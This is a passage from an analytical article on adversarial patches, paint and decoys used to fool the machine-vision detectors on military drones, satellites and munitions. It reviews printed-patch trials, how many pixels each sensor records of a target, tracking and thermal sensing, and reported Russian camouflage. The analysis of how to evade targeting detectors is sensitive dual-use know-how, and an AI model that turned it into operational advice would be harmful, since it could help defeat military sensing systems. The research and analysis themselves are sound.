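The same method had worked in image files. The table shows results for two of the detectors. Small patches were 160 pixels wide and large ones were 320. Average recall is the share of real vehicles for which the detector returns a box, averaged over several thresholds for box overlap.

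| Patch | Aircraft images: mAP | Aircraft images: recall | Drone images: mAP | Drone images: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Random, small | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Optimised, small | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Random, large | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Optimised, large | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Even under ideal digital conditions, the optimised patches hardly changed recall on the drone images, though they greatly reduced mAP. The detector still detected almost every vehicle it had found before, though perhaps with a lower score. The fall in mAP probably came mainly from false detections that ranked above the real vehicles, which would mean the patches acted mostly as decoys.

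Hartnett and colleagues ran several checks to find out why the printed patches failed. A patch pasted digitally into a frame of the desert footage worked, so the background was not the obstacle. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches also produced many false detections, while a photograph of a white wall produced none. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false detections on the patches.

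The close-ups suggest that printing had not ruined the patterns. However, a white wall is a weak control, because a sheet of random colours, which nobody photographed, might also have produced false detections.

The detectors were far from ideal. The one trained on satellite images scored an mAP of only 0.05 on its own test images, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline released with that collection. It labelled the Jeep a haul truck in one frame and a building in another. Hartnett and colleagues argue that many real users will also have to use roughly adapted models.

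### A patch forty times too small

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the main reason for the failure. Each pixel of the satellite images covered 0.3 m on the ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented an object

$$160 \times 0.3\ \mathrm{m} = 48\ \mathrm{m}$$

across. They printed it 1.2 m wide, one fortieth of that size. During optimisation, the patch was more than ten times as long as a Jeep. On the roof, it was less than a third of the Jeep's length.

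The patch also spanned far fewer pixels. The field of view of the drone's camera is unknown, but if it was as wide as that of the camera in the simulated city, each pixel in a 1,920-pixel frame would cover about 11 cm from 122 m. The patch would then be about 11 pixels wide instead of 160. The drone would have had to descend to about 8 m to record it at 160 pixels.

In a digital test, the design was very sensitive to size. In one example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its width eliminated its effect. Resizing the background by the same factor while leaving the patch unchanged had the same result.

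Such sensitivity is typical of a pattern optimised for one exact size, like Athalye's first altered cat photograph. Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft patch, however, kept some of its effect at half its width. They had scaled it to aircraft of different sizes during optimisation, which may have made it less dependent on an exact number of pixels.

The Jeep trial is not a strong test of expectation over transformation. Hartnett and colleagues used the method for only one patch, which they randomly resized to between half and twice its original width. They saw no clear improvement, but even the smallest simulated version was 80 pixels wide. They did not simulate rotation or changes in brightness.

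Scale may not explain all of the results. The close-up photographs probably did not show the patches within a few per cent of their optimised size, yet the detector still reported false objects. Producing false detections may require less precision than suppressing real ones, or any colourful sheet might have had the same effect.

### Printed patches on model cars

Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast cars with and without a printed patch, keeping the camera in the same position for each pair. They used the known length of each car to calculate the equivalent camera height for a full-size vehicle. Of the 24 pairs, 21 fell within the range of heights they had simulated, at the equivalent of about 21 to 49 m. RetinaNet found the car in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the patch.

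Zero successes do not prove that the true success rate is zero. If $p$ is the true rate and the attempts are independent, the chance of 21 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{21}$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 13.3\%.$$

The printed patch could therefore still have the 12.1% success rate that Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation for near-vertical views. They do not claim that it performed worse than the simulated patch.

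Even this bound may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven independent camera positions, which they photographed in different light. If every pair from the same position had the same outcome, there would be only seven independent attempts, and the bound would rise to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/7} \approx 35\%.$$

The patch hid a car once, in one of the three pairs excluded because they were too close. RetinaNet's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36, below the threshold of 0.50. Without the patch, RetinaNet had found the car in only two of those three pairs, so this single success is weak evidence of how well the patch works at close range.

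The patch did not generally lower confidence either. The average drop across the 21 pairs was 0.024, but almost all of it came from one camera position, where the drop was 0.15. The median drop across the seven positions was 0.0007.

The choice of detector made a clear result unlikely. In simulation, the patch had defeated RetinaNet in only 5.1% of views. At that rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that 21 independent attempts would all fail. The patch worked much better against SegFormer-B0, but this segmentation network outlined the model cars well enough for testing in only 5 of the 24 photographs taken without the patch. The trial therefore couldn't show whether a patch that was strong in simulation would still work when printed.

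Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 12.1% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs. They stress that their result does not extend to full-size vehicles outdoors. The patch was on the cars' cargo beds rather than their roofs.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three printed trials.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
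|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Three cars | One Jeep | Two model cars |
| Height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly 122 m | Equivalent to 21–49 m |
| Images used for optimisation | Photographs of the test sites | Other overhead images | Simulated city |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
| Measure | Average score | Inspection of frames | Missed cars |
| Result | Roof patches cut scores by 25–80% | No frame in which a patch worked | 0 successes in 21 pairs |

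The number of pixels could explain much of the difference between the first two trials. With a 24 mm lens on a sensor 23.5 mm wide, Du and colleagues' drone camera would capture a width of about 59 m on the ground from a height of 60 m. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the roof patch would span about 39 pixels, more than three times the estimate for the Jeep. In the simulated city, success against SegFormer-B0 also fell steeply as the patch covered fewer pixels.

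However, the detector may not process images at the sensor's full resolution. Woo and Lee shrank images to 256 pixels across before detection. If Du and colleagues did the same with whole frames, their patch would have been only about 5 pixels wide in the network's input and could have worked only through a few blocks of colour, much like the nearly uniform strips. It is impossible to say how many pixels the successful patches needed without knowing how the software cropped and resized the footage.

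Patch size may matter as much as height. Both Du and colleagues and Hartnett and colleagues used patches about 1.2 m wide. In the simulated city, a patch of that width with no limits on colour or detail defeated SegFormer-B0 only 4.2% of the time, and a printable one did so 0.1% of the time. The success rates for 2 m patches were 26.5% and 12.7%, although some optimisation settings also differed. These figures are for a segmentation network, but they suggest that a small patch can be weak even before printing.

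The trials also differed in how closely the training images matched the test images. The patches with the largest effects were trained on photographs of the places where Du and colleagues later used them. Hartnett and colleagues trained their patches on existing image collections and tested them at a new desert site, while Shrestha and colleagues trained theirs in a simulated city and tested them on photographs of model cars. A close match makes the attacker's task easier, but success is then weaker evidence that the patch would work elsewhere.

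The trials may disagree less than their results suggest, because they measured success differently. Most of the model cars normally scored 0.95 or higher, so a patch had to cut the score by nearly half to bring it below a threshold of 0.50. Under the rules Shrestha and colleagues used, a 25% reduction, such as the white car's in the car park, would count as a failed attack. The roof patches in the side street would usually have counted as successful, so the choice of measure explains only part of the difference.

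The trials also used few vehicles, which limits what they can show. Du and colleagues recorded 5,783 frames with patches, but neighbouring frames of the same car are nearly identical. Within one car park, the reduction ranged from 25% to 79%. If results vary that much between cars, a trial with one Jeep could easily miss an effect that would appear on another vehicle.

The trial changed too many things at once to establish why the patches failed in the desert. The patch had the wrong size and few pixels, and only one of the patches had any protection against changes in scale. Sunlight caused glare on the Jeep, and its wheels threw up dust. The phone photograph of the patches on the Jeep shows that the drone's height does not fully explain the failure, but that photograph differed from the successful close-ups in both lighting and scale.

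Colour is another possible cause. Du and colleagues penalised unprintable colours during optimisation, while Hartnett and colleagues only kept pixel values within the normal digital range. In the simulated city, three sets of colours with the same lightness and vividness but different hues gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. A printer that shifts hues might therefore weaken a patch considerably, even if its shapes stay clear.

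Without a printed control, the side-street footage cannot show how much of the patch's effect came from the optimised arrangement, how much from its colours and how much from covering the roof. Filming the same car with the optimised patch, a shuffled version in the same colours, a plain sheet and a bare roof would separate these causes. Repeating the comparison at several heights, with a fixed detection threshold, would show whether the patch stops working at heights where the detector can still find the car with a bare roof.

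## What the limits mean for long-range military sensing

Military cameras include those on satellites hundreds of kilometres above the target and those in seekers a few seconds from impact. How well a pattern works against them depends on how many pixels cover it and, if the detector misses the target, how soon another look or another sensor corrects the mistake. Distance alone doesn't determine how much detail a camera records, since a satellite can record a truck in more detail than a cheap drone does from 2 km.

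### Pixel budgets for four kinds of sensor

The table assumes a truck 7 m long and 2.5 m wide, carrying a panel 2 m square. The satellite records 0.3 m per pixel, like the satellite images Hartnett and colleagues used. The other rows are calculated for assumed cameras, not particular systems in service. The drone has the 500 mm lens from the earlier examples, with 0.01 milliradian per pixel. The ground sight has 0.05 milliradian per pixel, and the munition's wide-angle camera has 0.5.

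| Sensor | Distance | Length per pixel | Truck's length | Panel, seen face-on | Narrowest recordable pair of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | in orbit | 0.3 m | 23 pixels | 7 × 7 pixels | 0.6 m |
| Drone with long lens | 5 km | 0.05 m | 140 pixels | 40 × 40 pixels | 0.1 m |
| Drone with long lens | 10 km | 0.1 m | 70 pixels | 20 × 20 pixels | 0.2 m |
| Ground sight | 1 km | 0.05 m | 140 pixels | 40 × 40 pixels | 0.1 m |
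| Ground sight | 5 km | 0.25 m | 28 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels | 0.5 m |
| Munition | 2 km | 1 m | 7 pixels | 2 × 2 pixels | 2 m |
| Munition | 200 m | 0.1 m | 70 pixels | 20 × 20 pixels | 0.2 m |

These are best cases for the pattern. A satellite looking 30 degrees off vertical captures a roof panel at about 6 by 5 pixels, and only a panel on the truck's side is visible through a ground sight. Many satellites of this class also record colour about four times more coarsely than brightness. The panel would then span fewer than two colour samples on each side, a serious loss for designs that depend on colour.

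The panel measures at most 8 pixels a side in the satellite image, in the ground sight at 5 km and in the munition's view at 2 km. In the simulated city, the roof patch of Shrestha and colleagues had already lost nearly all its effect on SegFormer-B0 at about 25 pixels. That result is for one patch and one network, and a texture over the whole vehicle covers more pixels. The unrestricted textures of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues still hid most cars that measured about 36 by 14 pixels. The truck in the satellite image measures 23 by 8, fewer than 40% as many pixels, so even the result most favourable to the attacker does not cover a target this small.

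### What a longer lens costs

A longer lens puts more pixels on a distant target but narrows the view. From 5 km overhead, a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels covers 960 by 540 m through a 50 mm lens and 96 by 54 m through a 500 mm lens. Searching one square kilometre takes about 2 frames with the short lens and more than 190 with the long one.

Operators therefore have a reason to search with a wide view and inspect with a narrow one. In the wide view, the panel is only 4 pixels a side, so it can do little more than a plain sheet could. In the narrow view it is 40 pixels a side, but the operator points the long lens at the truck only because something there has already attracted attention. A drone that scans slowly with the long lens would be an exception, because its detector would process the pattern in full detail during the search.

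If the software shrinks each frame to a width of 640 pixels, the 40-pixel panel becomes 13 pixels wide and loses detail that the lens captured. Cutting the frame into tiles keeps that detail but requires about six runs of the network per frame.

A longer lens does not restore contrast lost to haze, so a sight that magnifies enough to resolve the panel at 5 km might still produce only a faint image of it.

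### A camera that closes on its target

A munition with a camera flies from far away to its target, so it passes through the distances at which a pattern works best. In the next table, a drone with the wide-angle camera flies level at 40 m/s, 100 m above the ground, towards a truck that stands across its path.

| Horizontal distance | Time left | Truck's length | Roof panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 50 s | 7 pixels | 2 × 0.1 pixels |
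| 1,000 m | 25 s | 14 pixels | 4 × 0.4 pixels |
| 500 m | 12.5 s | 27 pixels | 8 × 1.5 pixels |
| 200 m | 5 s | 63 pixels | 18 × 8 pixels |
| 100 m | 2.5 s | 99 pixels | 28 × 20 pixels |

Because the drone approaches low, the roof panel covers fewer than two rows of pixels until the drone is within 500 m. A panel on the truck's side would cover 4 by 4 pixels at 1 km and 8 by 8 at 500 m. Either way, the camera resolves the pattern late, and the same design then has to work while it grows several times larger in the image and the camera sees the roof less edge-on.

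How much a late error matters depends on the range at which the munition locks on, which is when its software fixes on one object and begins to follow it. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the US-made Hornet attack drone, which Ukraine uses, reportedly offers a "choose-and-forget" attack. The operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. If the operator chooses at 1 km, the roof panel has not affected the choice.

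After lock-on, the pattern would have to make the software lose a target that it is already following. Suppose the detector fails completely for the last $t$ seconds and the drone steers for where the truck should be at its last known speed and direction. The drone then misses by however far the truck departs from that prediction. For a constant acceleration $a$, the distance is

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2.$$

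A truck that brakes at 1 m/s² would be 12.5 m from its predicted position after 5 seconds and 3.1 m after 2.5 seconds, while a parked truck would still be at its predicted position.

The calculation would be wrong for a munition that has to confirm its target again just before impact and breaks off if it cannot. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), military aviation writer Thomas Newdick describes a similar case, in which the software might not identify a distorted truck with the certainty it needs before attacking. However, he presumes that the painted Russian trucks are meant to escape notice during the search, not in the last moments of an attack.

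### Repeated looks

Nearly all the success rates in the literature are for single images, while a drone records video. Suppose a pattern cuts the chance of detection to 20% per frame. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection in 30 frames would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{30} \approx 99.9\%.$$

The argument that one second of video defeats a pattern that works in four frames out of five assumes that one detection is enough and that each frame gives an independent chance of detection. Both assumptions are usually false.

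One detection is rarely enough, because detectors also raise false alarms. If a patch of ground causes a false alarm in 1% of independent frames, the chance of at least one in 30 frames is 26%. Requiring at least three hits lowers it to 0.3%. Requiring more hits also helps the attacker. If the detector has a 20% chance of detecting the truck in each frame, it gets at least 3 hits in 30 frames 96% of the time, but at least 10 hits only 6% of the time.

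Successive frames are also very similar, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. A crude model of this divides the 30 frames into equal groups and treats all frames within a group as identical.

| Groups of identical frames | At least 1 hit | At least 3 hits | At least 10 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9% | 96% | 6% |
| 10 | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

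Correlation between frames makes a single hit less likely but ten hits more likely, because when the pattern fails, it fails for many frames in a row.

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used video of vehicles 1 to 4.5 km away. They trained their detector on only one frame every half second because they considered that directly neighbouring frames contained no new information for it. By that standard, one second of video at 30 frames per second counts as two looks instead of 30, and the chance of at least one detection falls from 99.9% to 36%.

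Longer observation changes the result again because it covers more viewing angles. The vehicles in that video drove in a circle 100 m across at about 16 km/h, so each turned by 2.5 degrees in half a second and the camera recorded most of its sides within a minute, or 120 half-second looks. A drone that circles the truck will therefore also view it from angles at which the pattern is weak, while one that hovers at an angle where the pattern works may never detect it.

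### Tracking

A tracker links detections from successive frames into one moving object and predicts where that object will appear next. Suppose it starts a track after detecting an object in three out of five frames, taken half a second apart. Five frames are enough 99% of the time if the chance of detection in each frame is 90%, but only 6% of the time if it is 20%. At a 20% chance, if each group of five frames counts separately, the probability of having started a track reaches 30% after 15 seconds and 76% after a minute. A real tracker would do somewhat better because it would also count detections that straddle two groups.

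A pattern this strong could therefore delay a track for a good part of a minute, which might be long enough against a drone that is only passing over. If the drone can stay, the pattern mostly just postpones the track. Once the track exists, the tracker can fill gaps between detections by predicting the object's position. If it drops an object after ten misses in a row, any particular run of ten looks has an 11% chance of ending the track, so the pattern may interrupt tracking repeatedly but not prevent it.

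These calculations assume a fixed 20% chance, but the actual chance would change as the drone approached or turned. Similarly, in the experiments on stop signs and self-driving cars described earlier, attacks that often fooled the detector did not make the whole system run the stop sign.

### Other sensors and human reviewers

A printed pattern is meant to change how a surface looks in visible light, but thermal cameras record heat. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan of the Canadian research institute Project Ploughshares says disruptive paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, adds in the same report that the level of protection also depends on whether the paint reduces the vehicle's thermal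 signature.

If a pattern lowers detection to 20% in visible light and leaves a thermal detector at 80%, at least one of the two finds the truck

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.8) = 84\%$$

of the time, provided that their misses are unrelated. Fog or a tree can blind both at once, so the true figure would often be lower. Software that looks for movement is a further check, because a driving truck moves across the image whatever its colour.

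Human review protects less than it seems to because it comes after the software's search. In the system Adhikari and colleagues describe, software searches the footage and a person confirms or rejects what it flags, so that person never sees a truck the software misses. Review corrects false alarms and decoys, but it catches hidden vehicles only if somebody also watches the raw footage.

Anyone watching will usually notice a garish pattern, and software can learn to notice it too. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten tested whether a detector could find adversarial patches. He pasted ten published patches onto satellite images at random sizes and positions and trained a detector on the result. On 1,029 test images, it scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The training and test images used the same ten patches, so the score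 is weak evidence of how well the detector would find an unfamiliar design. It also doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a real panel that the optics had reduced to 7 pixels a side.

Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, designed patches to maximise the detector's error while limiting how noticeable their colours are. Such a patch has less contrast, so haze and blur would erase it at a shorter range. At long range, an attacker has to choose between a pattern that people overlook and one that the camera can record.

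### An attack that distance does not weaken

Van Lier and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO studied an attack that avoids the camera's optics by adding a faint pattern to each video frame after it is recorded. The pattern covered the whole frame and changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for an untrained viewer to notice easily.

Van Lier and colleagues targeted a YOLOv3 detector trained on daytime infrared video of nine vehicles, including a tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck. With full knowledge of the detector, they optimised the pattern using only footage from 1,500 m, then applied it at seven other distances.

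| Distance | mAP without the pattern | mAP with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The study's abstract gives the median reduction in mAP as more than 95%. The results for the separate distances range from 78% to 100%, with a median of 90%, so 90% is the safer figure to use. Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by less than 1% on average, and a shuffled version of the pattern lowered it by 16%, so the arrangement of the pixels clearly mattered.

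An attacker who can alter the video stream can add a pattern directly to the image. Distance doesn't degrade this pattern, because it never passes through air or a lens. A vehicle at 4 km is a quarter as long in the image as one at 1 km, but the added pattern is the same in both frames. Painted patterns are weak at long range because of the path between the target and the sensor, so their weakness gives no reason to think that the network is robust.

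The two cases differ in more than their optics, since the digital pattern also covered the background. But van Lier and colleagues note that their pattern contains detail so fine that a camera lens might normally remove it, and they suggest that a defender could look for such detail as evidence of tampering. If an attacker could paint a contrast this faint onto a scene, 5 km of air at a visibility of 10 km would reduce a swing of 16 brightness levels to about 2.

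Getting into the video stream is a different problem from painting a truck. Van Lier and colleagues think a successful attack is unlikely because military systems have several layers of security, but that it could be severe. The pattern was also specific to its camera. The researchers trained a separate detector for each type of footage, and a pattern made for one type lowered mAP on the others by only 2% to 42%.

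The first column of numbers shows that, even without an attack, this detector's score fell from 0.86 at 1 km to 0.10 at 4.5 km. A pattern painted on the vehicle could have lowered the score only a little further at that distance.

### A realistic alternative or an overstated threat

Adhikari and colleagues concluded from their tests on aircraft that patches are a "realistic alternative" to traditional camouflage. After their printed patches failed in the desert, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the threat from such attacks "may be overstated". These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers concern targets of very different sizes.

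The larger patch in the first study was 20% as wide as the aircraft's box. A patch of the same proportion would be 3 m wide (10 pixels at the satellite resolution used above) on a 15 m fighter, 8 m (27 pixels) on a 40 m airliner, and 1.4 m (fewer than 5 pixels) on the 7 m truck. A parked airliner, unlike a truck, therefore has room for a pattern that a satellite can record. Attackers also have an advantage against satellites that they lack against drones, because a satellite pass may yield only one image, leaving no others in which to detect a target missed in the first.

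The case for patches still has two large gaps. First, Adhikari and colleagues never printed a patch. They expected real patches to behave like the digital ones because they had simulated changes of scale, rotation, noise and contrast, and because printed patches had worked against person detectors at close range. Second, they compared patches with nets only indirectly. They describe their random-noise patch as similar to a camouflage net, but it covered at most 4% of the aircraft's bounding box, whereas a net is meant to cover the whole aircraft. The tests show that an optimised patch works better than a random-noise patch of the same size, but not that it works better than a net.

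Hartnett and colleagues propose the stronger standard of comparison, arguing that an attack deserves attention as a threat only if it works at least about as well as simple camouflage or decoys, which require no knowledge of the detector. They did not make this comparison either, because their patches had no effect worth comparing. They also conjecture that it would probably be very hard to make a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions, even with far greater resources.

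The Jeep trial is weak evidence for that conjecture because the printed patches were a fortieth of their intended size. The pixel budget supports it better. The sceptical reading is more convincing for truck-sized vehicles viewed from orbit, or from several kilometres through a modest lens. The question is open for large aircraft and ships until somebody prints a full-size pattern and photographs it from above.

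### Compared with nets, paint and decoys

Aircraft and other large equipment are hard to hide by traditional means. Adhikari and colleagues start from this problem, as do Wise and Plested. An optimised pattern is meant to hide the whole object while covering a small part of it.

At long range, adversarial patterns lose their cost advantage, because only a large pattern of coarse blocks remains visible through the optics, and applying one costs about as much as applying ordinary camouflage paint. Optimisation can still improve such a pattern, as it did for the 15 cm squares of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, but their simulation did not include a camouflage net or a standard military paint scheme.

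Conventional camouflage does not depend on a particular network, whereas a computed pattern may lose its effect if the other side retrains its detector. Paint that matches the ground lowers contrast for both human and machine observers. A net can hide a vehicle's shape whatever software examines the image, and some nets also reduce heat or radar signatures.

A decoy such as a dummy vehicle has to show the features that a detector uses to recognize a real one, so a blurred image may make it more convincing. An adversarial pattern relies on a different kind of error and needs an image sharp enough to preserve its structure. Decoys can also deceive a human reviewer, which a conspicuous patch cannot.

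### What armies have done so far

Reports of visual tricks against machine vision have come from Ukraine since 2023, when tyres appeared on the wings of parked Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024, without giving figures, that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

Photographs of Russian military trucks painted in bold black and white began to circulate in late May 2026. Newdick distinguishes two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the vehicle down to the tyres. RFE/RL reports that the designs appeared while Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles with drones up to 200 km behind the front.

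None of these reports describes a pattern computed to fool a neural network, though an army that had one would have good reason to keep it secret. The stripes are better understood as an unoptimised change of appearance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that they push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer resembles the images on which the detector was trained. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls a detector's dependence on very specific features "brittleness".

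The mechanism is plausible and needs no access to the detector, but the same optical limits apply. If each stripe were 30 cm wide, the munition camera assumed above could distinguish the light stripes from the dark ones only within about 600 m. From farther away, it would record a pale truck without stripes. Any effect at that distance would come from the unusual colour, so plain grey paint might work just as well.

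It is unknown whether the stripes work. One Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to be useful only briefly, because Ukraine can retrain its software on thousands of images of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the pattern. Newdick notes that a drone could even be trained to search for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on one pattern might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle.

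Remote operators still fly most combat drones, and stripes are unlikely to fool them, according to an *Economist* article summarised in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Where that is so, the paint can help only by keeping the truck from being flagged.

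Russian forces have since tried decoys as well. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* reported pickup trucks along roads in occupied territory with dummies in helmets and camouflage beside mock machine guns. The displays imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says that the dummies are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, and that there are no reliable data on whether they work.

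Loss reports would not easily supply such data. A photograph of a burnt-out striped truck does not show whether software or a person chose it as a target, and a truck that arrives safely may never have passed under a drone. Even the purpose of a new colour can be uncertain. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* reports that Russian military trucks began to appear in orange instead of their usual blue. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, suggested that the painters might have wanted to confuse the drones' software, followed a fashion for autumn, or run out of blue paint.
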